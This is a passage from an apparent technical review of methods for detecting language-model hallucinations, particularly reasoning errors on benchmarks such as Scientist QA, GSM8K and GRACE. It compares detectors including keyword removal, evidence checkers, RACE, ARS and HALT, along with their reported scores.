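Research on ordinary questions casts further doubt on the idea that errors are hard to detect because the model knows the facts. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) retested 14 hallucination methods on two models. They counted a wrong answer as a failure to use accessible knowledge if rewording the question, changing the instructions or changing the sampling settings ever produced the right one. The detectors struggled most with the errors that none of these changes fixed.

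Part of this result follows from the definition. If a rewording or a new sample fixes an error, the model's answers vary, and sampling-based detectors measure that variation. The definition is also lenient, because one right answer is enough to qualify, and the typical question in this group got a right answer on only 13% to 17% of its rewordings. Scientist QA tests knowledge differently. A model can know both separate facts and still fail every rewording of the question that combines them, and Kim and colleagues would put that error in their hard group.

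Models also make errors on single facts that they have shown they know. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with different prompts. The models then got 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate. A linear probe trained on such errors under one kind of prompt worked almost as well under the others. So errors on known facts also occur outside inference tasks, and a suitably trained probe can detect them from the model's hidden states.

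### Removing the keyword

*When the Wrong Key Wins*, a follow-up by Tong, Bai and colleagues that shares several authors with the first study, bases a detector on this explanation. Removing a misleading phrase that caused a wrong answer should let the model produce the right one, whereas removing a phrase that supports a right answer should only leave the model uncertain.

The method needs a rival answer to compare with the one the model chose. It computes the average log probability per token of each and takes the difference, called the margin:

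m = ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rival)

It then goes through the prompt two words at a time, replacing each pair's embeddings (the vectors that represent the words inside the model) with an average embedding and recording how much the margin falls. It deletes the most influential pair from the text and repeats the procedure on what remains. A logistic regression, trained on answers marked right or wrong, combines these changes in the margin with information from the hidden states.

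In one example, the model wrongly ranked Peter Higgs above Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. Removing the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" changed the margin to −0.33, putting Hawking first. In another, the model correctly ranked Shinya Yamanaka first by a margin of 1.63, and removing the most influential phrase cut this to 0.01.

The detector scores 0.910 on the Scientist QA questions where Llama-3.1-8B knows both facts, far above SAPLMA's 0.671. It scores 0.794 on all the questions. When both facts are known, it scores 0.822 with Mistral-7B and 0.861 with Qwen2.5-7B.

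Removing keywords contributes less to these scores than the method's name suggests. With Llama, the detector scores 0.894 using the hidden states for both answers, without removing any words. Removing random words instead of the influential ones gives 0.889, against 0.908 for the full method in the same comparison. Without a rival answer, the method still scores 0.866. The rival answer and the removal therefore seem to supply much the same information, at least for Llama. Removal matters more for Qwen, where it raises the score from 0.762 to 0.853. It also matters more for questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, on which Tong and colleagues tested the detector without retraining it.

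Knowing the rival answer is also a considerable advantage. Scientist QA offers two candidates, one of which is always right, so whenever the model is wrong, the rival is the correct answer. Open questions don't come with such a pair. Another limit is that the detector needs labelled answers to train on, and it does less well when they come from a different dataset. With Llama, a detector trained on TriviaQA scores 0.709 on DROP, compared with 0.919 for one trained on DROP itself.

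Tong and colleagues' other experiments support the account better than the detector's score does. They took 91 errors in which one phrase favoured the wrong scientist and another favoured the right one. When they sampled new answers to the unchanged questions, the model gave the right name 38% of the time. Neutralising the misleading phrase raised this to 52%, neutralising the helpful phrase lowered it to 15%, and neutralising a random phrase instead of the misleading one left it at 38%. Phrases do compete as the account describes, but because the model was right 38% of the time on the unchanged questions, these errors were far from perfectly consistent.

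To test the role of frequency, they invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three small models on sentences that linked some people to an institution more often than others. The more unequal the exposure, the more a mention of the institution moved the model towards the person it had seen linked to it most often. The direction was the same in all nine runs, although the effect was about ten times as large for Ministral as for Llama. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) similarly reports that, in models trained from scratch, the hallucination rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of how much more popular one piece of knowledge was than another. Frequency can therefore create such a bias, but it is unknown whether it caused the errors in Scientist QA.

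### Why the method does worse on arithmetic

On GSM8K, the keyword detector scores only 0.747 with Llama, and 0.744 with Mistral and 0.760 with Qwen on the same answers. Tong and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors arise over many steps instead of from one misleading phrase.

Deleting a phrase from a question can uncover a right answer that the phrase was suppressing only if the question can still be answered without it. A Scientist QA question can be answered without the shared biographical details. But in the problem about Mrs. Lim's cows, the phrase a model might misread says that this morning's yield was 18 gallons lower, and the problem has no solution without that information.

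The rival answers also differ, because GSM8K supplies no wrong alternatives. A language model wrote a rival for each solution, so the rival to a wrong answer is no longer guaranteed to be right. This probably isn't the main cause of the low score, because the detector did well on DROP, where the rivals were made in the same way. On GSM8K, leaving the rival out raised Llama's score slightly, to 0.754.

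### Four kinds of error

Tong and colleagues extend the account to explain why different detectors do well on different datasets. They divide errors into four kinds, each of which should suit a particular type of detector. The table gives each kind's share of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, with the keyword detector's AUROC in the last row. A few errors fit none of the four kinds.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | What should detect it | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Scientist QA, facts known |
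|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | the model firmly prefers a false answer | outside evidence | 47.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Knowledge deficit | the model has no clear preference | uncertainty or hidden states | 37.4% | 21.0% | 14.6% |
| Context distraction | the model knows the answer but something in the prompt misleads it | keyword removal | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Unstable inference | the model's answer changes between attempts | uncertainty or hidden states | 2.4% | 20.0% | 26.1% |
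| *Keyword detector's AUROC* | | | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.910 |

If the account is right, uncertainty should be a weak signal on TriviaQA, where nearly half the errors are firm false beliefs, and a stronger one on GSM8K, where 41% come from missing knowledge or unstable inference. SelfCheckGPT does score slightly higher on GSM8K, but semantic entropy scores much lower there than on TriviaQA. Its difficulty grouping long solutions explains this drop better than the mix of errors does.

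The keyword detector doesn't follow the predicted pattern either. It should do best where context distraction is common, but its highest score is on TriviaQA, which has the least. Context distraction accounts for 57% of the errors on both DROP and Scientist QA with known facts, so its frequency doesn't explain why semantic entropy scores 0.752 on DROP but 0.518 on Scientist QA.

These mismatches are less damaging because the labels mean different things on different datasets. Tong and colleagues assigned the labels after the model had answered, using six new answers to each question it had got wrong and a separate test of what it could do, which differed between datasets.

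For TriviaQA, where the original prompt included a retrieved passage and two possible answers, the researchers removed the passage and compared the likelihoods of the two answers. If the resulting score favoured the wrong answer by more than three to one, they labelled the error wrong knowledge. They did not use the six new answers to assign this label. A model could therefore have "wrong knowledge" and still change its answer from one attempt to the next, in which case semantic entropy could detect the error.

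For GSM8K, the model was given the calculations from the reference solution with the results removed, to check whether it could complete them. In Mrs. Lim's case, that means working out 68 − 18, adding up the three yields, subtracting 24 and multiplying by $3.50. If a model can do those sums but gets the original problem wrong in at least five of six attempts, the error is labeled "context distraction". But the test leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding what to calculate. This group makes up 47% of all errors, and many of them may be failures to turn a story into the right equations, with no misleading association involved.

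Tong and colleagues warn that the percentages aren't strictly comparable across datasets, and they put more trust in comparisons within one dataset. Restricting Scientist QA to questions with known facts raises the share of context distraction from 35% to 57% and the keyword detector's score from 0.794 to 0.910, as predicted. It also cuts the share of knowledge deficits from 43% to 15%, which should lower the uncertainty detectors' scores, but they barely change.

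They also found that combining the keyword detector with SelfCheckGPT on GSM8K raises AUROC to 0.82, from 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT alone in that test. This fits the idea that the two detect different errors, though combining two imperfect detectors often helps for other reasons too. A more direct test would calculate each detector's AUROC for each kind of error, using one dataset and one set of labelling rules.

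## Why is it hard to check a conclusion against its source?

An evidence-based detector compares the output with a source text and ignores how sure the model was, so a confident error should be no harder to catch than a hesitant one. On Scientist QA, such a detector beat all the others when it had both scientists' profiles. But an answer reached by inference may not appear in the source, so the detector may have no sentence to compare it with.

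### From claim to verdict

A typical evidence-based detector splits an output into small claims, looks for evidence on each one in the source, and judges whether the evidence supports it. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, describe this procedure formally. They break a claim into sub-claims and record three things for each:

(hᵢ, pᵢ, yᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the sub-claim, pᵢ is the evidence and yᵢ is the verdict. The verdict is "entailed" if the evidence supports the sub-claim, "contradicted" if it opposes it, and "neutral" if it does neither. The whole claim passes only if every verdict is "entailed". In the paper's example, a claim says charity can be wrong when people do it with the wrong intentions and when it perpetuates dependency. The source supports only the part about dependency, so the claim fails.

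This rule treats a sentence as a list of facts joined by "and", which works well for summaries. If a summary says that a company missed its forecast and closed a factory, a detector can check the two facts separately. A conclusion also depends on how the facts are related. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) warns that splitting a complex claim can put too much weight on isolated parts and lose the causal links between them.

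### A valid conclusion that neither passage states

Suppose one passage says Jane Austen was born in 1775 and another says Charles Dickens was born in 1812. A model concludes that Austen was in her thirties when Dickens was born. This is correct, since she must have been 36 or 37.

A sentence-by-sentence check compares the conclusion with the first passage, which doesn't mention Dickens, and then with the second, which doesn't mention Austen. Neither passage implies the conclusion, so the detector flags it. Splitting the claim doesn't solve the problem, because the detector could confirm the two birth years separately even if the model had wrongly said that Austen was in her forties.

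To get this right, the detector has to consider both passages together and do the subtraction. The checking prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells a language model to mark a passage as partial support if it establishes only one of the premises a claim needs. When several premises together support a claim, the model must explain why they are enough. *InFi-Check* (2026) similarly builds training data by having language models find the source sentences behind each sentence of a claim, then having three models vote on whether those sentences support it. Both methods depend on the checker making the inference correctly, so the checker can fail in the same way as the model it is checking.

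### Real quotations, reversed condition

A detector can also pass a conclusion that it should flag. Suppose a source says that a group must be united to influence legislation, and that a certain farmers' group is united. A model quotes both sentences accurately and concludes that the farmers will influence legislation. But the source makes unity a necessary condition, not a sufficient one:

- **What the source says:** if a group influences legislation, it is united.
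- **What the model assumes:** if a group is united, it influences legislation.

A detector that checks the quotations will find both in the source, and even the words of the conclusion appear there. The error is only in the step from the quotations to the conclusion.

The sentence about unity comes from an exam passage in the benchmark of reasoning errors presented in *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B distorted it differently, writing that an inability to unite was necessary for political influence.

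*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes groundedness from validity. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information supplied, and valid if it follows from the earlier steps. If the source gives 1955 as the year Einstein died, a step that gives 1965 is ungrounded. If earlier steps put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76, the same step is also invalid.

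A detector that is good at one of these judgments may be poor at the other. Lee and Hockenmaier examined published results on REVEAL, a set of human-labelled reasoning steps for commonsense questions. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another did well on groundedness but fell more than 10 percentage points behind large language models on validity. This result comes from one small model and may not hold for others. Pham and colleagues also point out a weakness in the groundedness labels. The models in REVEAL answered from memory and REVEAL's creators retrieved evidence afterwards, so a step may count as unsupported only because the search missed the right page.

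*SAFE* (2026) prompts the model to limit each reasoning step to a single action and label it "Attribution" or "Logical". The label identifies the type of step for the checker.

### MiniCheck on trivia and arithmetic

*When the Wrong Key Wins* tests two versions of MiniCheck, the detector that did so well on Scientist QA, on other answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The basic version measures only the source's support for the model's answer. The contrastive version, which produced the Scientist QA scores, also takes account of the support for a rival answer. These are the AUROC scores:

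| Version | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.658 | 0.604 | 0.558 |
| Contrastive | 0.823 | 0.526 | 0.506 |

The contrastive version does well on trivia but is close to guessing on both inference tasks. Some of this drop probably occurs because the model's answer and the rival answer can both be wrong on GSM8K and DROP, whereas one of them is always right on TriviaQA. For example, if Mrs. Lim earned $616 for her milk, but the model's answer is $504 and the rival answer is $588, the source supports neither, so subtracting one support score from the other reveals little.

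The basic version avoids this problem, and its score drops much less. Compared with TriviaQA, it scores 0.10 lower on GSM8K and 0.05 lower on DROP, though sampling noise could account for much of the DROP difference. These scores are better evidence of a gap than the contrastive version's, but the basic version is weak even on TriviaQA, where it scores 0.658.

It is also unclear what MiniCheck compared the answers with, because the appendix mentions only "the supplied evidence" without identifying it for these three datasets. It was probably the text in the prompt: a retrieved passage for TriviaQA, the paragraph for DROP and the problem itself for GSM8K. A worked solution seems unlikely, because a detector given the correct final number should have done better than 0.558.

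The low GSM8K scores are easy to understand if the evidence was the problem itself. Mrs. Lim's problem mentions neither $616 nor $504, so a detector that can't do the arithmetic has no basis for favoring one figure over the other and may label both unsupported.

MiniCheck may be a poor representative of evidence-based detectors. Eliav and colleagues tested it on three datasets of claims written by language models, none of them mathematical. It was right 56% to 66% of the time, while eight general-purpose language models were right 67% to 86% of the time without special instructions.

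### Is inference harder to check?

GRACE allows a more direct comparison, because Pham and colleagues labelled individual steps instead of final answers. Ten models answered questions from supplied passages and wrote out their reasoning in numbered steps with citations. Human annotators then judged 2,044 steps from 437 of these reasoning traces. A step counts as faithful if the passages support it or it follows validly from them, so the conclusion about Austen's age would count as faithful.

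The benchmark has two tracks. The grounding track uses MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The inference track uses LogiQA and ReClor, a set of questions from American graduate and law school admission tests. Pham and colleagues removed more than half of the questions in each inference dataset, mostly because their answers needed information beyond the passage.

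At least 98% of the errors in the logic datasets are reasoning failures, and at least 97% of those in the multi-hop datasets are mishandled evidence. These percentages come from a language model's critiques of a much larger set of traces, not from the human labels.

The line between grounding errors and inference errors is also less clear than the percentages make it seem. In one case, a model found no passage on where the director Mario Bava had died, so it chose Rome because his film was Italian and the only Polish embassy mentioned was there. This was classified as a grounding error, meaning mishandled evidence, but it is also a bad inference. In a case classified as an inference error, a model given a passage about an alliance that fought Napoleon described him as a member, which looks more like misreading than faulty logic.

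Pham and colleagues then had language models find the faulty steps. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty steps that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table averages the two datasets in each track. "Trained" means the model learned from 6,915 other traces labelled by language models.

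| Checker | Grounding | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Whether the inference track is harder depends on the checker. Gemini-3.1-Pro does better on it, and Gemma does about equally well on both tracks. GPT-5.4 does worse on inference, and the small models do much worse.

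The scores may also make inference look harder than it is, because F1 usually depends on how common errors are. Annotators marked 44% and 49% of the steps in the two grounding datasets as faulty, but only about 30% in the inference datasets. If F1 measures how well a checker finds faulty steps, as it normally does, a checker that catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones on both tracks would score 0.79 on grounding and 0.71 on inference. That difference is large enough to explain the gaps for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but not the gap of 0.22 for the trained Llama.

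The tracks also differ in source length, typically 1,562 words in the grounding track and 128 in the inference track, so finding the relevant sentence is much harder in the grounding track. Pham and colleagues chose test traces on which three language-model judges had disagreed, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary reasoning, especially for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was one of the judges.

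Training brings both 8-billion-parameter models within about 0.02 of Gemini-3.1-Pro on grounding. They also improve a lot on inference, but remain 0.18 and 0.28 behind. Small models seem able to learn to match steps with evidence, but judging whether a step follows may take a more capable model.

Telling a checker what to look for also helps. The prompts listed four kinds of error for each track, and the inference list included reversed conditions and conclusions stronger than their premises. Without these lists, Gemma's score fell by 0.10 on inference and 0.07 on grounding, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell by 0.09 and 0.03.

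### Right answers with faulty steps

About half (49.5%) of the GRACE traces with at least one faulty step still reach the right answer. The share is similar on the two tracks, at 51.6% for grounding and 47.3% for inference.

Sometimes the model corrects itself. In one exam question, the principle is that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton sells a bicycle with bad brakes and says it works well, but knows very little about its condition. Qwen3-8B first wrote that the case fitted the principle, then wrote in the next step that Wilton didn't know about the defect, and chose the right answer.

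In other cases the faulty step is true but unsupported. Qwen3.5-27B was asked for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters, and it relied on the fact that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. This fact isn't in the passages, so the step counts as unfaithful even though the answer was right.

A flagged step is therefore not always a reason to reject the answer.

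### Making the checker find its evidence

Many checkers ask a language model directly whether a source supports a claim. Eliav and colleagues instead instruct the model to reason by splitting the claim into parts, finding evidence for each part, classifying the parts and combining the verdicts. They compared the two approaches with eight models on three datasets, which cover fact verification, long answers to questions and summaries of dialogue.

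The four models trained to reason at length gained an average of 3.76 percentage points in accuracy. The largest gain was on dialogue summaries, where QwQ-32B-Preview rose from 70.2% to 79.8%. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 1.8 points on long answers. The four ordinary models gained about half as much on average, but all of them got worse on dialogue summaries, with Qwen-Plus losing 7.2 points.

To find out which instructions helped, Eliav and colleagues added them one at a time, using 100 claims from each dataset. Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy changed as follows:

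| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.1% |
| Split the claim | 73.3% |
| Also separate "contradicted" from "neutral" | 75.0% |
| Also find evidence for each part | 76.4% |

The finer verdicts and the search for evidence produced the gain, and splitting the claim didn't help by itself. Two of the researchers also read the models' reasoning on a sample of 40 claims and found that DeepSeek-R1 handled the evidence correctly for 97% of sub-claims with the full instructions, compared with 72% without them.

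These results don't show that the method works on mathematics or formal logic, because none of the three datasets tests either. Better evidence would help with the conclusion about Austen only if the model found both birth years and subtracted one from the other. With the farmers' group, the model could find the real sentence about unity and still misread it as a guarantee of success. Step verifiers for mathematics, by contrast, check the reasoning step itself.

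### Small checkers and several documents

Running a large language model on every claim takes a lot of computation, so smaller checkers are attractive. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, trained small models to decide whether a document contains enough information to answer a question. On SQuAD 2.0, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the 355-million-parameter RoBERTa-large was right 90.2% of the time. A trained Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.1% but needed about 15 times as much computation per question. GPT-4o reached 95.5% without extra training.

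These small models assess the document before an answer exists. They can flag an inadequate document, but they can't detect when an answer based on an adequate document reverses one of its conditions.

Abbes and colleagues also didn't test small models on questions that combine several documents, such as those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so their study doesn't show whether small models fail at such questions. They suggest that small models suit tasks where the support is in one place, but in the Austen and Dickens example it is split across two passages. In GRACE, a trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.72 at finding faulty steps on MuSiQue, close to Gemma-4-31B's 0.73. The Qwen3 model is still about 11 times the size of RoBERTa-large.

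## Which detectors work better on reasoning?

Each explanation for the gap suggests a fix. If harmless differences between long solutions make sampling-based detectors less accurate, comparing only the essential steps should help. If averaging token probabilities hides one bad step, reading them in order should help. But a fix supports its explanation only if it raises scores more on inference tasks than on factual questions, because a generally better detector would score higher on both. Keyword removal, which targets misleading associations, works well on Scientist QA but does worst on GSM8K. Most of the other fixes improve detection on both kinds of task without reliably closing the gap.

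### Comparing the working as well as the answers

A model's sampled responses may agree on a wrong answer but reach it through different reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces RACE, a detector that checks for such differences. In an example from the paper's 2026 conference version, a model has to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four answers are New York City, so a detector that compares only the answers would find mostly agreement, but the chains of thought behind those three answers each name a different company: Smith Barney, Smith & Nance and Ogilvy.

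RACE uses a main solution and five extra samples. A language model with 8 billion parameters trims each chain of thought to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- **Reasoning consistency:** how strongly the sampled chains contradict each step of the main chain, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer.
- **Answer uncertainty:** the entropy of the final answers after grouping by meaning, adjusted for how similar the answers in each group are.
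- **Alignment:** how uncertain the sampled answers look to a language model that has read the main chain.
- **Coherence:** the share of names and other entities in the original chain that the trimmed version leaves out, as a sign of speculation.

The first three come from an identity for the joint uncertainty of the reasoning R and the answer A, given the question Q:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q)

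The last term is the information that the reasoning and the answer share. The alignment score is meant to estimate −I, but it measures something closer to H(A | R, Q), which equals H(A | Q) − I. Adding it to H(A | Q) therefore counts the answer's uncertainty twice. This doesn't make the score less useful in practice, but the total isn't an estimate of joint uncertainty.

Across six reasoning models and four question-answering datasets, RACE beats every other detector in 23 of 24 comparisons. Its advantage over the answer-uncertainty score alone averages about 0.03 on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA. If reading the reasoning chain mainly helped to detect errors of inference, the gain should be larger on HotpotQA, although many HotpotQA questions need only look-ups.

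The effect of trimming is better evidence about causes. When Wang and colleagues compared untrimmed chains on HotpotQA, the consistency score had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.66 with five of the models. Trimming the chains raised the AUROC to between 0.75 and 0.80. So the chains do disagree more when the answer is wrong, but irrelevant material hides much of the disagreement.

How a detector compares short answers also matters. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scores only 0.60 to 0.65 with those five models, while the answer-uncertainty score gets 0.77 to 0.89 from the same kind of samples. Both results support the idea that sampling-based detectors often fail because they compare outputs badly, and they show that this can happen on trivia too.

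Wang and colleagues didn't test RACE on mathematics, but *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* did. On GSM8K, RACE scores 0.73 with Qwen3-8B, the same as semantic entropy. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it scores 0.69, against 0.62 for semantic entropy. These scores are somewhat uncertain, because the same paper reports 0.50 for RACE on TriviaQA with the DeepSeek model, while Wang and colleagues report 0.82.

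In that comparison, semantic entropy does better on GSM8K than on TriviaQA with both models (0.73 against 0.58, and 0.62 against 0.50), the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. Reasoning models put their working in a separate chain before they answer, which may leave semantic entropy with shorter texts to group. That would fit the grouping explanation, but the low TriviaQA scores are still odd.

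### Making hidden states easier to read

The same paper proposes ARS, a detector designed to make probes work better. It relies on the assumption that a small disturbance inside the model is often more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

To create training data, the researchers let the model finish its chain of thought, then add random noise to the hidden state at the chain's last token. The model writes its answer from this disturbed state. They repeat this six times and have the model judge which new answers agree with the original, so no one has to mark the answers right or wrong.

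ARS then learns a projection that moves the hidden states of agreeing answers closer to the original's and pushes the others away. If s⁺ is the original's similarity to an agreeing answer and the s⁻ are its similarities to disagreeing ones, training minimises

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

where τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. A probe then reads the projected states. The noise is needed only in training, so a new answer requires no extra samples.

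The table gives AUROC before and after the projection. CCS is a probe that trains without right-or-wrong labels.

| Probe and model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen3-8B | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.78 → 0.90 | 0.67 → 0.78 |
| Supervised, DeepSeek 8B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.49 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.80 |
| CCS, Qwen3-8B | 0.67 → 0.87 | 0.59 → 0.89 | 0.58 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.79 |
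| CCS, DeepSeek 8B | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.86 |

(An earlier version of the paper gave the supervised Qwen probe lower starting scores on TruthfulQA and MATH-500.)

In the first row, the probe appears to correct the weakness on reasoning. It gains 0.05 on each factual dataset and 0.11 to 0.12 on mathematics, which nearly closes the gap between TriviaQA and GSM8K. In the second row, the gain is 0.39 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on GSM8K, which creates a gap where there was none. The MATH-500 scores are imprecise because the test set has only 125 problems.

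ARS applies a linear projection to the hidden states, so it can't add information to them. The supervised probe has a hidden layer that could, in principle, have learned the same projection, so its low scores before ARS must come at least partly from a failure to learn from the available labels. On TriviaQA, the probe scores 0.49 on the original states and 0.87 on the projected ones, so a low probe score is poor evidence that the states lack the information. This also applies to weak probe results on mathematics.

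It is less clear how well the projection transfers. On TriviaQA, a projection learned on GSM8K gives 0.88, compared with 0.92 for one learned on TriviaQA itself and 0.87 for the probe without any projection. The description suggests that the final probe was trained on TriviaQA labels. If so, 0.87 is the relevant baseline, and the GSM8K projection improves on it by only 0.01.

ARS also depends on wrong answers being fragile. If Mrs. Lim's $504 survives every disturbance, it looks as stable as the correct $616. The researchers used stability alone to classify Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers as correct or incorrect, and got 80.7% right. That figure is impressive only if the model makes many mistakes, because calling every answer correct would be 90% accurate for a model that solves 90% of the problems.

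### Keeping one bad step visible

Averaging over 200 tokens can hide a single uncertain one. Shapiro and colleagues' detector, HALT, avoids this by reading the probabilities in order. At each token, it takes the log probabilities of 20 candidate tokens and adds five features, such as their entropy and the change in the model's certainty since the previous token. A small recurrent network reads this sequence in both directions. HALT then averages only the 15% of positions where the network responds most strongly, so the rest of the solution doesn't dilute a short run of uncertain tokens.

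HALT reaches an overall macro-F1 of 0.67, while classifiers trained on summary statistics of the same probabilities reach at most 0.43. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong outputs. The order of the probabilities therefore seems to matter. But if averaging were a problem mainly for reasoning tasks, HALT's advantage should be largest there. The table compares HALT with the best of four simple averages on each task, using probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B.

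| Task | Best simple average | HALT |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Summarisation | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| World knowledge | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Algorithmic reasoning | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Writing code | 0.67 | 0.48 |

HALT gains 0.25 on question answering but only 0.06 on mathematics, and it does much worse than an average on code. Of the tasks here, only algorithmic reasoning fits the prediction well.

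These differences partly reflect the choice of measure. Shapiro and colleagues set one threshold for all tasks, and a macro-F1 near 0.25 usually means a detector put almost every output in the same class. Such a detector may still rank outputs fairly well. On RAGTruth, for example, HALT leads perplexity by 0.40 in macro-F1 (0.66 to 0.26) but by only 0.08 in AUROC (0.71 to 0.63).

Length explains little of HALT's success. Across the whole test set, length alone has an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. A text classifier trained on the same data has a macro-F1 of only 0.54 on mathematics, so the probabilities contain information that the classifier didn't find in the wording.

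In the main tests, however, Llama was given solutions it hadn't written, and the probability it assigned to each token was recorded. A model may assign high probability to its own mistakes even if it assigns low probability to mistakes from other sources. Shapiro and colleagues did test HALT on Llama's own outputs, where its AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD and 0.65 on HotpotQA, but not on mathematics. HALT also needs retraining for each model. Its overall macro-F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.54 when it uses probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B instead.

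Process reward models address the same problem by scoring each step. A survey by Wang and colleagues (not the group behind RACE) contrasts them with outcome reward models, which give a whole solution one score. Suppose a solution to Mrs. Lim's problem starts by misreading this morning's yield as 18 gallons, but every later step follows correctly. A process reward model might score the four steps 0.2, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. Their average is 0.76, which looks safe, but their product is 0.17. If each score is read as the chance that a step is right given the steps before it, the product is the chance that the whole solution is right.

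According to the survey, Lightman and colleagues found that process reward models gave more reliable feedback than outcome reward models. This supports checking steps, but it doesn't show that process reward models work equally well on other kinds of inference. Training them requires labels for each reasoning step, and a step in a legal argument is harder to label than a subtraction.

The closest evidence from other subjects is indirect. Pham and colleagues trained small checkers to judge single steps, and these did worse on logic questions than on matching steps with passages. V-STaR, which judges whole solutions, does better on GSM8K than on TriviaQA or TruthfulQA.

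### Do facts and reasoning need separate signals?

Song and colleagues argue that checks of the reasoning miss false facts and that internal signals miss logical errors. If so, a detector that combines the two should do well on every kind of task.

The combined detector has the model answer a question twice, once directly and once with a chain of thought. It also gives the model its direct answer and asks it to guess the question. If the guess is quite different from the original question, the answer may not fit that question. The detector splits the chain of thought at words such as "therefore" and "because", turns each piece into a vector and summarises the sequence of vectors.

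The detector multiplies its summary of the chain by a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1. It computes this number from its representations of the question, the direct answer and the reconstructed question, so it can reduce the influence of a chain that looks irrelevant. A final network compares the two kinds of evidence and estimates whether the answer is a hallucination.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the combined detector has an AUROC of 0.84 on TruthfulQA, 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on GSM8K. It beats the best earlier detector on each dataset by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, respectively. This makes the choice of detector less dependent on the task, but the combined detector still performs worse on GSM8K than on TriviaQA. The difference is 0.07, compared with 0.05 when the best earlier detector is chosen for each dataset.

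The combination also has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from labelled answers, while HaloScope, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy don't. GSM8K is the only inference dataset in the study, so it's unclear whether the combination helps with logic or with comparing facts.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, propose a more theoretical division. They represent the correct answer by a vector u\* and the model's output by u_h. Writing E[u_h] for the average over all the outputs the model might produce, they begin with the triangle inequality:

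‖u\* − u_h‖ ≤ ‖u\* − E[u_h]‖ + ‖u_h − E[u_h]‖

The first term is how far the model's average output is from the truth, which they call data-driven risk. The second is how far this particular output is from the average, which they call reasoning-driven risk. They then bound each term, which gives

‖u\* − u_h‖ ≤ (1 + k_pt log O(P, L) + k ε_mismatch/Signal_k) × inf ‖u\* − u‖ + |ℒ| exp(−Kε²/C) × α(e^(βT) − 1)

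The terms have the following meanings:

- **inf ‖u\* − u‖** is the distance from the correct answer to the nearest representation u that the model can reach.
- **P** and **L** are the number of parameters and the length of the prompt.
- **ε_mismatch** measures how far the task's data differ from what the model was trained for, and **Signal_k** measures how strongly the model represents the task along its k main directions.
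- **K** is the number of sampled solutions, **|ℒ|** is the total number of sampled trajectories, and **ε** is an error tolerance.
- **T** is the number of tokens, and **β** limits how fast a small disturbance can grow from one token to the next.
- **k_pt**, **C** and **α** are constants that depend on the model and the task, as does **k** where it multiplies the mismatch.

The factor e^(βT) − 1 reflects the idea that small errors have more room to grow in long solutions. If β is 0.01, the factor is 0.22 for a 20-token answer and 6.4 for a 200-token solution. But this is only an upper limit, so it doesn't establish Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that actual errors grow exponentially with length.

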